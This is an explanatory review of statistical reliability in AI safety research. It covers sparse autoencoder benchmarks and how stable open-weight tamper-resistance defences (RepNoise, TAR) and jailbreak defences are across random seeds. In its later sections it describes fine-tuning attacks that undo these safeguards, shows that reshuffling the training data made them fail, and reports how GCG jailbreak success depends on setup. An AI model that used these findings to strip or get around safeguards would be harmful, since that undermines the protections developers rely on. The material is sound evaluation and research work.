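1. Test whether B is worse than A by less than 3 points.
2. Test whether B is better than A by less than 3 points.
3. Claim equivalence only if both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level.

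This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests uses a 5% significance level.

For 12 harmful answers against 7, the 90% interval runs from about 2 points in A's favour to 12 in B's, so the team can't claim equivalence. But if B is cheaper to run, the team may only need to know that B is not much worse. That requires only the first test, called a *non-inferiority test*, which B passes with the margin set at 3 points. The team's data are too weak to show that B's model is safer than A's, but they do show that it is at most slightly less safe on prompts like these.

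Showing that two defences are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both had a true harm rate of 7%, the team would need about 1,240 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. If the claim is about the methods in general rather than a single run of each, and harm rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the team would need about 18 runs of each method.

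Nguyen and colleagues call RepNoise and BECON "comparable" at the higher learning rate because their means are 0.7 points apart. The 90% interval for that difference extends more than 30 points in each direction. Three seeds are far too few to show that the methods perform equally well, and a much bigger gap in either direction would not be surprising.

### Spread between runs

RepNoise and BECON differ most clearly in how much their scores vary. Randomness in the answers to 699 questions could account for a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points. That is enough to explain BECON's spread at 20 epochs, but RepNoise's spread is more than eight times BECON's. The standard test for comparing variances gives a p-value of about 0.025 at 20 epochs and 0.003 at the higher learning rate. But the test relies heavily on the scores being normally distributed, and RepNoise's look more like one success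 and two failures. Even if the scores are normally distributed, the true ratio of the standard deviations at 20 epochs could be anywhere from 1.4 to 56.

Ortin recommends reporting this spread separately from the uncertainty of the average. More runs narrow the confidence interval around the average, but they don't make the method more consistent. Consistency can matter as much as the average for a safeguard, because a developer usually releases one model from a single run. If a developer needs a harmful score below 30% after the 20-epoch attack, all three BECON models pass, but only one RepNoise model does.

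However, a consistent method isn't always preferable. If the requirement is below 20%, one RepNoise model passes and none of the BECON models do. A developer could train several RepNoise models, attack each one and release the best. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, applying RepNoise took 2.6 hours and applying BECON took 5.7, so applying RepNoise twice would take less time than applying BECON once. The developer would have to retest the chosen model with new questions and new attacks, because the best of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

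This works only if the variation comes from training the defence. If it comes from the attacker's fine-tuning, the attacker can try several seeds and keep the most harmful model, so the defences should be compared on their worst scores, which at 20 epochs were 44% for RepNoise and 27% for BECON. Nguyen and colleagues' results don't separate the two sources. A team could separate them by training three defended models, attacking each with three seeds, and reporting all nine scores. It should also report how many attacks the worst score was taken from, because the worst of nine will usually be higher than the worst of three.

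## Sparse autoencoders: what small benchmarks favoured and larger ones found

After several years of work on sparse autoencoders, interpretability researchers repeated some of the comparisons that had encouraged them, this time using more datasets, more seeds or stronger baselines. Several early conclusions changed, but only some of them because the original samples were small.

### How new kinds of SAE won favour

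At any point inside a language model, its activity is a list of numbers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 of them, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. An SAE has an *encoder*, which turns this list into a much longer one in which only some dozens or hundreds of entries are active at a time, and a *decoder*, which rebuilds the original list from those entries. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single concept. In the basic design, training minimises:

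reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

In 2023, a team at Anthropic and another led by Cunningham found that many of the features sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extracted from small models were easy to interpret. Researchers soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Several differ mainly in how they select active features. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number for each input.

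Nobody knows which concepts a model really uses, so developers could not check their features against a correct list. They usually showed instead that a new kind of SAE reconstructed the model's activity better with the same number of active features. A common score is the *loss recovered*:

(H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal error in predicting the next word, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activity, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace that activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

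In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that an SAE can score highly without having useful features. An SAE with unlimited features could give every possible state of the model its own feature. It would reconstruct every state perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### SAEBench and its small sets of data

SAEBench was an attempt to measure what users of SAEs care about. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds and scored them on eight measures. Three of these measures matter most here.

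*Sparse probing* tests whether a concept is concentrated in a few features. Researchers pick the feature that differs most between texts with and without the concept, train a probe on that feature alone, and record the probe's accuracy. They repeat this with two and five features.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data. For example, researchers might train it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it can succeed by detecting gender. They then switch off the features most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. Suppose the biased probe originally scores 60% and a properly trained one scores 90%. If switching off ten features raises the biased probe's score to 66%, it closes 6 points of the 30-point gap, so the SCR score is 6 ÷ 30, or 0.2.

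*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. If switching off the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 12 points and the others' by 2 points on average, the score is 0.10.

Sparse probing uses five datasets, which Karvonen and colleagues divide into 35 tasks, but tasks from the same dataset are not independent. SCR and TPP use two datasets each, which is too few for any test that treats each dataset as one observation.

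The clearest winner was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features so that the smaller sets can reconstruct the activity on their own. In the usual range of sparsity it was best on five of the eight measures, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed better. Karvonen and colleagues report that it led by 30% to 40% on SCR and on a measure of whether specific features sometimes activate in place of a general one.

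The lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and two models are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of training probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. With 113 tasks, the rank procedure described earlier can distinguish between methods that it could not with five.

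Their main design imitates a researcher who already has several kinds of probe and is considering adding another. They call it a "quiver of arrows":

1. Train five kinds of ordinary probe on the model's raw activity, trying ten settings for each.
2. Choose the probe that does best on validation data, and score it on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the options, choose again in the same way, and score the new choice.
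4. Compare the two test scores.

The score is the *AUC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. (This is the probability of superiority again, applied to examples instead of runs.)

With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because validation scores are noisy, so the new probe sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck and then does worse on the test data.

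Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help much in such easy conditions. They thought that a short list of meaningful features might help when an ordinary probe had too little good data to learn from, so they tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
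| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text or altered names | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

They dropped the quiver in the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. In the first three, SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of the 50 settings. On shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text. The evidence on shifted data is weaker than the rest because it comes from eight datasets.

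Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because the earlier result came from a single dataset and relied on a weak baseline. Anthropic's SAE probe used each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt. The baseline did the same with the model's raw activations, which works poorly because a single raw activation seldom has a meaning of its own.

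To test the second explanation, they compared different ways of combining words. SAE probes that used only the last word beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that used every word beat a last-word baseline on 19.6%. When the baseline could also use every word, through a learned weighting, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. (These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper says it used 60 for this experiment. The effect of the better baseline therefore seems to rest on about five datasets.)

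SAE probes lost on about four in five datasets even against the weaker last-word baseline, so testing on many datasets might have corrected the original claim without a better baseline. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this directly, because the original dataset isn't public.

Kantamneni and Engels nearly made similar mistakes themselves. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe early wins for SAEs on some very noisy datasets. They had picked the best method for each dataset by its test score, which favours lucky results, and the advantage disappeared when they used validation scores instead.

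They also tested all eight kinds of SAE and found a slight upward trend in probing performance over time, which was not statistically significant. In a later post, they conclude that SAEs had improved only marginally on this task, if at all. That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because each kind of SAE is one observation, and with eight observations a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Using 113 datasets makes each observation more precise but doesn't add any.

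### Would a perfect SAE have won?

One reader of the post objected that even an ideal SAE might do worse than the baselines in this comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues took all activations from the one layer where the baselines did best on average. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak signals, while an SAE probe limited to 16 or 128 features cannot. Someone replied that this was right in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. Running the quiver at several layers would show whether it does.

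SAEs also did better as a tool for exploration than as a classifier. In a dataset for distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, an SAE feature that responded to punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI text usually ended with a full stop and the human text with a space. An ordinary probe also revealed this flaw, but Kantamneni and Engels say it was considerably easier to find with existing SAE tools.

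In another of their examples, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature did much better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences. But once the labels were corrected, the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences. The feature must therefore have done worse than the probe on the sentences that had been labelled correctly from the start.

### Steering and AxBench

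Researchers also use SAEs for *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity to push its answers towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways of doing this. SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than steering with a *difference in means*, which is the model's average activity on text with the concept minus its average on text without it.

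Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the original result. Steering with an SAE requires choosing which of its many thousands of features represents the concept. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. The original result therefore seems to reflect badly chosen features as much as bad SAEs. However, SAEs were appealing partly because they find concepts without labelled examples, and selecting features this way gives up some of that advantage.

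*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, discusses a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language. A difference-in-means method scored 84.5 when calculated from raw activations and 42.3 when calculated from SAE features. The gap is far too wide to be a near tie, but the two methods worked at different layers of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the result therefore favours one complete procedure over another and doesn't show that the SAE itself caused the difference.

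### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced they were giving SAE research lower priority. Their test case was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples with four jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two different jailbreaks.

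Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, with no limit on the number of features. This probe also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. The restriction to a few features therefore can't be the whole explanation.

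The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had used them to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and removed those differences before training any probe. Without that help, the ordinary probes might have learned to rely on the formatting.

Thousands of examples make the result fairly precise, but only for this one concept. Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the 113-dataset study, AxBench, an unsuccessful attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and how few convincing successes SAEs had produced despite so much work. These sources are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the team's leader, worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset one. However, the tasks were different, and AxBench came from another group.

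Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepted the experiments but disagreed about what they tested. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. When a simple method beats an SAE, Marks would often conclude that the task didn't need interpretability, which counts against the whole field, not only SAEs.

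Nanda replied that DeepMind had based its decision on the combined evidence, including known defects of SAEs. He said he would also have been content if SAEs had performed almost as well as linear probes, but the gap was large enough to suggest that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the inference from probing results to the quality of an SAE's features. It is less relevant to the decision itself, because DeepMind wanted tools that would help with practical tasks.

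Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, and thought future work should focus on known defects rather than small gains in reconstruction.

### Partly random SAEs

A trained SAE's score is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained one would get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values while the rest trained normally. The table gives their averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs its input. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in a model's answers, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

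| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but neither baseline does so on both sparse probing and causal editing. The scores they cite come from different baselines. The random decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the decoder kept near its initial values scored 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72.

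Their significance tests don't support a tie either. The trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across different models, layers and kinds of SAE. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are not evidence that the two versions perform equally well.

The decoder kept "near" its random start could also learn a good deal. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

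The fully random decoder provides the stronger evidence. A trained SAE gets a sparse probing score of 0.72, but random directions with a trained encoder get 0.69, and guessing would give about 0.5. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

A separate experiment also raises doubts about reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so they would have looked about equally good on reconstruction alone. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

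Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

### Chanin's audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, examined that benchmark's measures directly. He first scored one finished SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any spread in the scores was noise from the benchmark. The table includes sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets.

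| Measure | Datasets | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 113 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 5 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 2 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 2 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, if each is scored once, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation s. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and because Chanin estimated s from only five scores, the difference must be 2.78 times that size to be significant. For TPP with 50 features, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score.

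Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three evaluations of each SAE and 1.5s with five. (The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which are too low.)

The extra datasets seem to help make sae-probes steadier, but its more careful method for choosing the probe's settings also contributes. The advantage nearly disappears when the probe uses five features instead of one, with a standard deviation of 0.002 compared with 0.003 for the original version.

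These thresholds account for variation in the evaluation, but not between training runs. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, sparse probing scores for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, about three times the 0.009 in the table. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differed from those in the table, but a lead of 0.035 is probably not reliable when each SAE was trained only once.

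### Four variants, three seeds

To measure the effect of training seeds, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested sets of features the training used at each step, a small change of the kind developers often compare. He scored each of the 12 runs at nine points after a warm-up, then divided the variation in each measure into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes during a run.

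For SCR with ten features, the variant accounted for 9% of the variation. For sparse probing with one feature, the variant accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%. Chanin counted a measure as clearly separating the variants if the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, and only 7 of 34 measures passed. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the number of features in use. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and one of the causal editing scores.

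The editing score probably shouldn't be on the list. Chanin set the 20% threshold with a simulation that treated the nine scores from each run as independent, but they come from the same SAE at different stages of training. If each of the 12 runs counts as one observation, the published shares for the editing score give a p-value of about 0.1. The ranking of the variants on this score also differed a lot between the three seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. On the four reconstruction and feature-use measures, the ranking was the same for every seed, a correlation of 1.0.

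On nine of the 34 measures, including SCR with ten features, each seed picked a different winner. A developer who had trained each variant once could have reported any of three variants as the best. Chanin notes that this is not strong evidence of noise. If winners were random, three seeds would pick three different variants 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 measures.

The result also doesn't prove that the measures are bad, because four SAEs this similar may be almost equally good at most things, in which case no measure should separate them. When Chanin compared four SAEs that differed more, the rankings from different measures were much more strongly correlated (0.44 on average, against 0.08 for the similar SAEs). SAEBench can therefore distinguish some very different designs, but the field mostly needs it to detect small improvements.

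### Scores that fall during training

Chanin found another problem with SCR and TPP, which more seeds would not fix. When he scored SAEs throughout a long training run, both measures fell as training continued if he switched off many features at a time. TPP fell for all four SAEs when he switched off 50 or more features, and SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten. A developer who relied on these scores would stop training early.

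Training can make features worse, for example by splitting one concept across several of them, which is a possible defence of the measures. Chanin's test on artificial data is stronger evidence against them, because there he knew the true features. He built a perfect SAE from those features, and SCR with ten features ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score lower. At the standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with quality. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting, but this fell to −0.10 on another version of the artificial data.

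Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP, but they detect one fault that his preferred measure, sae-probes, misses. When he shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction, SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Sparse probing and sae-probes hardly changed, because they never use the decoder. A developer who relied on sae-probes alone could therefore get an excellent score for an SAE that would be useless for steering.

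This also casts doubt on the Matryoshka SAE's original success, because a higher SCR score may not mean a better SAE. Noise is an unlikely explanation for its lead. A 30% lead on an SCR score of around 0.26 would be about 0.08, well above the 0.03 that evaluation noise could explain, and Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at several levels of sparsity, though they didn't repeat the training with new seeds.

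### Datasets, baselines or measures

For each of these reversals, it helps to ask whether the original comparison would have given the later answer if it had been run with more datasets or seeds.

| Earlier result | Later result | Would more datasets or seeds have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones | They lose on most datasets | Probably, but the baseline was also weak |
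| SAE probes win on some noisy datasets | The gain vanishes when validation scores decide | Partly; choosing by test score was the main error |
| New kinds of SAE reconstruct better | They show no clear gain in probing | No, reconstruction was the wrong measure |
| Matryoshka SAEs lead on SCR | SCR may not track quality | No, the measure is doubtful |
| One of several similar SAEs is best | Another is best with a new seed | Yes |
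| Trained SAEs score well on standard measures | Partly random ones come close | No, a baseline was missing |
| SAEs steer poorly | They come close to LoRA with better-chosen features | No, the choice of features was poor |

Using too few seeds or datasets best explains the unstable rankings of similar SAEs, and it contributed to the early success in probing. The field probably lost more time to other mistakes. Developers spent over a year improving reconstruction, and measuring it with a hundred seeds would not have shown whether the features were useful. More precise scores might even have made them more confident in the wrong goal.

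In AxBench, the SAEs did much better at steering after someone else put more effort into them. A weak comparison can therefore hurt the newer method too, although researchers usually worry that a team has put too little effort into its baselines.

Exploration remains the strongest argument for SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a reusable set of features can help people discover things they did not know to look for, which a probe for a predefined concept cannot do. Most of the evidence so far is individual examples, such as the full stops in ChatGPT's text. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a fairer test in which researchers do many interpretability tasks in a short time, and SAEs might win because they are quicker to use.

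## Defences against fine-tuning and jailbreaks: rankings that changed with the seed

Some safety defences protect *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, against attackers who fine-tune them. Others protect against jailbreaks, where the attacker controls only the prompt. Developers of both kinds have reported large gains from single runs. In repeated tests, some of these gains disappeared and others held up.

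### What the defences promise

Developers of an open-weight model can't filter requests or withdraw the model once people have copies, so any protection has to be in the weights. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for such a defence. Making the model harmful should take more fine-tuning than an attacker has the resources for. The defence should also work against harmful examples that its developers never used, leave the model's other abilities intact, and let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

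To test the first requirement, researchers attack the defended model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, then ask it new harmful questions and have a classifier score the answers. They vary the strength of the attack and compare the scores with those of other defences after the same attacks.

Jailbreak defences are meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests however an attacker words them. Researchers compare these defences by attack success rate, ideally together with the share of harmless requests that the model still answers.

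### RepNoise and seed 42

Rosati and colleagues tested their defence, RepNoise, against six fine-tuning attacks on a Llama-2 chat model. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after the attacks, and the model with RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13. No other defence kept the score low against all six.

They report a p-value below 0.001 from a Mann-Whitney test. With six attacks per method, that test can't give a p-value below 0.002, so they must have counted individual answers as observations. The p-value is therefore good evidence about the trained models, but little evidence about how RepNoise would do if someone trained it again.

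All the main results come from seed 42, which Rosati and colleagues say they chose at random. They also searched a grid of up to 630 combinations of settings for the defence, apparently with the same seed. The best of so many combinations probably did well partly by luck with that seed, so it should do somewhat worse on average with other seeds.

An appendix describes two other seeds. With seed 17, the defence withstood longer attacks than it had with seed 42. With seed 7, it failed at an attack strength that it had resisted in the main results. Rosati and colleagues say they left averages over seeds out of the main paper because of this "hyper sensitivity", which they acknowledge as a limitation. This seems the wrong way round, because readers most need to see several seeds when the results depend on them so heavily. (One sentence in the appendix says that the seeds "were cherry-picked",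 but the context suggests that a "not" has gone missing.)

### The same attacks in a different order

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original attacks on the defended model that Rosati and colleagues had released, using the same code, data, settings and classifier. They changed only the order of the harmful examples, which the original code had kept fixed, by shuffling them with five different seeds.

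The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, and Qi and colleagues reproduced them when they turned shuffling off. But at the two higher attack strengths, the highest harmfulness score of the five runs was almost as high as the undefended model's.

These reruns all started from one defended model, so their spread comes from the attack. The original attack code had no randomness, so the differences between seeds 7, 17 and 42 presumably came from training the defence. RepNoise's effectiveness therefore seems to depend on chance both when a developer trains the model and when an attacker fine-tunes it.

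Since an attacker can try again, a developer needs to know what share of attack runs succeed, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If a defence holds in one run, the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate is 95%. If it holds in all of five runs, the limit is 45%, and it must hold in 29 straight runs to bring the limit below 10%. Even then, an attacker who made ten attempts with an attack that works 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

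### TAR and the library that ignored seeds

Qi and colleagues found the same problem in a second defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed TAR mainly to prevent a model from using knowledge that could help someone make weapons (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). During training, TAR simulates short fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model's weights so that these attacks fail. The main test uses multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and random guessing would get 25% of them right.

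The original version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its attacks on the biosecurity model, five times each. Originally, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy back to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of the reruns, but accuracy exceeded 60% in the best run of each attack, compared with about 70% for the model with no defence.

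Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data. They found that they had missed this because a data-loading library had replaced their seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used to train the defence. Running more seeds would not have revealed the problem, because the library ignored whatever seed they set.

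With the fault corrected, they repeated each attack with three seeds and found that the defence held up consistently for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks. The table gives the average accuracy on the dangerous subjects after 24 to 26 attacks, so lower is better. LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, was the best baseline in all three subjects.

| Subject | No defence | LLMU | TAR |
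|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

TAR kept its first place, with leads of 13 to 26 points, but its developers had to narrow their claim. The ICLR 2025 abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* refers to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average.

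Qi and colleagues object to averaging over attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues, who report such averages, acknowledge that robustness still varies for some kinds of fine-tuning. Their averages are reasonable evidence that TAR is better than LLMU, but they can't show that a model with TAR is safe to release.

Both defences also did much worse when Qi and colleagues made small changes to the attacks' settings or used different training software. Running the original attacks with a hundred seeds would not have exposed these weaknesses, because it would only have measured more precisely how well the defences resisted those attacks.

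### RepNoise as a baseline

RepNoise remained a baseline for later defences. Tamirisa and colleagues compared it with a version of TAR that protects refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against RepNoise and 63.9% against TAR.

However, RepNoise was applied to a Llama-2 model and TAR to a newer Llama-3 model, so the 10.6-point gap mixes the effect of the defence with that of the model. A fairer baseline is the same Llama-3 model with only its ordinary refusal training. Jailbreaks succeeded against that model 72.5% of the time, which reduces TAR's lead to 8.6 points. The revised paper lists the results averaged over three seeds, and this comparison isn't among them.

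In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* still compared BECON with RepNoise on one seed in its main tables. RepNoise led in two settings, but that lead disappeared with two more seeds. When a baseline varies this much between seeds, a single run can make a new defence look much better or worse than it is.

### Jailbreaks and the details of the attack

Jailbreak tests usually don't change the model's weights, so the order of the training data can't affect the results once the model is trained. But the tests involve many small technical choices that papers often don't report. Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of some of these choices by running the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 HarmBench prompts. They varied details such as the message template, the numerical precision of the weights and the filter for unusable text. A careful researcher might have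 chosen any of the settings they tried.

With five such setups, the attack succeeded 71%, 73%, 77%, 78% and 85% of the time. Without the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, it succeeded 47% of the time.

Chance could account for part of the spread between 71% and 85%. If the five setups were equally good and each had its own random sample of 100 prompts, success rates this uneven would occur about 16% of the time. Since all five used the same prompts, a paired test would probably be more sensitive, but it requires the result for each prompt. GCG's search is also partly random, so repeating each setup with several seeds would be the best check. The 47% is too far below the others for chance to plausibly explain it.

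In another of their experiments, with a clearer result, an easily missed formatting mistake reduced GCG's success rate against a Llama-2 model from 91% to 63%. A team that made this mistake when testing its own defence, but copied the undefended model's score from a paper without the mistake, could report a 28-point improvement from a defence that did nothing.

The choice of judge can matter almost as much. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges score about 5.3 million answers from ten attacks on 25 models. One judge was generally stricter, but the gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Because the gap varies, the two judges can rank models differently no matter how many answers they score.

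### Was o1 better on both counts?

Beyer and colleagues also reanalysed a prominent 2024 result from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who reported that o1, an early reasoning model, was a "Pareto improvement" on other leading models, meaning it was better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues asked whether public test sets alone would support this claim in a comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They estimated most of the numbers by measuring a published chart, so the counts are approximate.

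| Test | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 313 | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human judges | 313 | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 250 | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

The claim requires o1 to be better on both tests, but the difference on XSTest isn't significant. The clear win on StrongREJECT also depends on the judge. The automated judge scored Claude about 11 points lower than the human raters did, and o1 only 4.5 points lower.

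Beyer and colleagues stress that Guan and colleagues' overall findings remain well supported, because OpenAI also used larger internal datasets. But outsiders can't check those datasets, and most academic groups have only the public ones.

The XSTest result is inconclusive and is not evidence that o1 was no better. If the true rates were 92.8% and 88.8%, a test with 250 prompts would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 815 prompts per model, so the 1,306 in CoCoNot would have been enough.

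These p-values also don't account for both models having answered the same prompts. McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.002 if the 18 harmless requests that o1 got wrong were all among the 28 that Claude got wrong, and 0.18 if none were. Calculating the actual value requires the item-level results.

### Gains that held up

*DACE* trains two models against each other. One rewrites harmful requests to make them more likely to succeed, and the other learns to refuse them. The attacking model earns a reward for trying neglected combinations of topic and style, and the defending model keeps training on attacks that worked earlier. MAGIC, the closest competing method, uses the same two-player design without these additions.

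The study tested both methods on three base models, using five automated attacks and a set of unmodified harmful requests. DACE had the lower attack success rate in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 4.3, 6.9 and 11.3 percentage points on the three models. Some individual gaps are tiny. On one model, GCG succeeded 10.31% of the time against DACE and 11.25% against MAGIC, which looks like a difference of three prompts out of 320. Other gaps are far too large for the choice of prompts to explain. On a Llama model, for example, the PAIR attack succeeded 7.19% of the time against DACE and 20.94% against MAGIC.

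The leads on the main safety measures also survived retraining with three seeds. The four margins *DACE* quotes are about 3 to 10 times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations, so its description of them as one to two orders of magnitude above the spread between seeds is generous. They are still strong evidence, because three runs per method are usually enough to detect gaps this large. The main tables take MAGIC's scores from MAGIC's own paper, which is another reason to give the repeated runs more weight.

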